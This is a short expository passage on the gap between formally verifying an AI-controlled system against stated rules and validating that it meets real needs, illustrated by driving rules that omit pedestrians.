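A system can also be proved robust under rules that are wrong or incomplete. Renkhoff and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need. The driving rules in the experiment by Manginas and colleagues mention red lights and cars in front, but not pedestrians. A car could be certified to satisfy both rules and still accelerate towards someone on a crossing.
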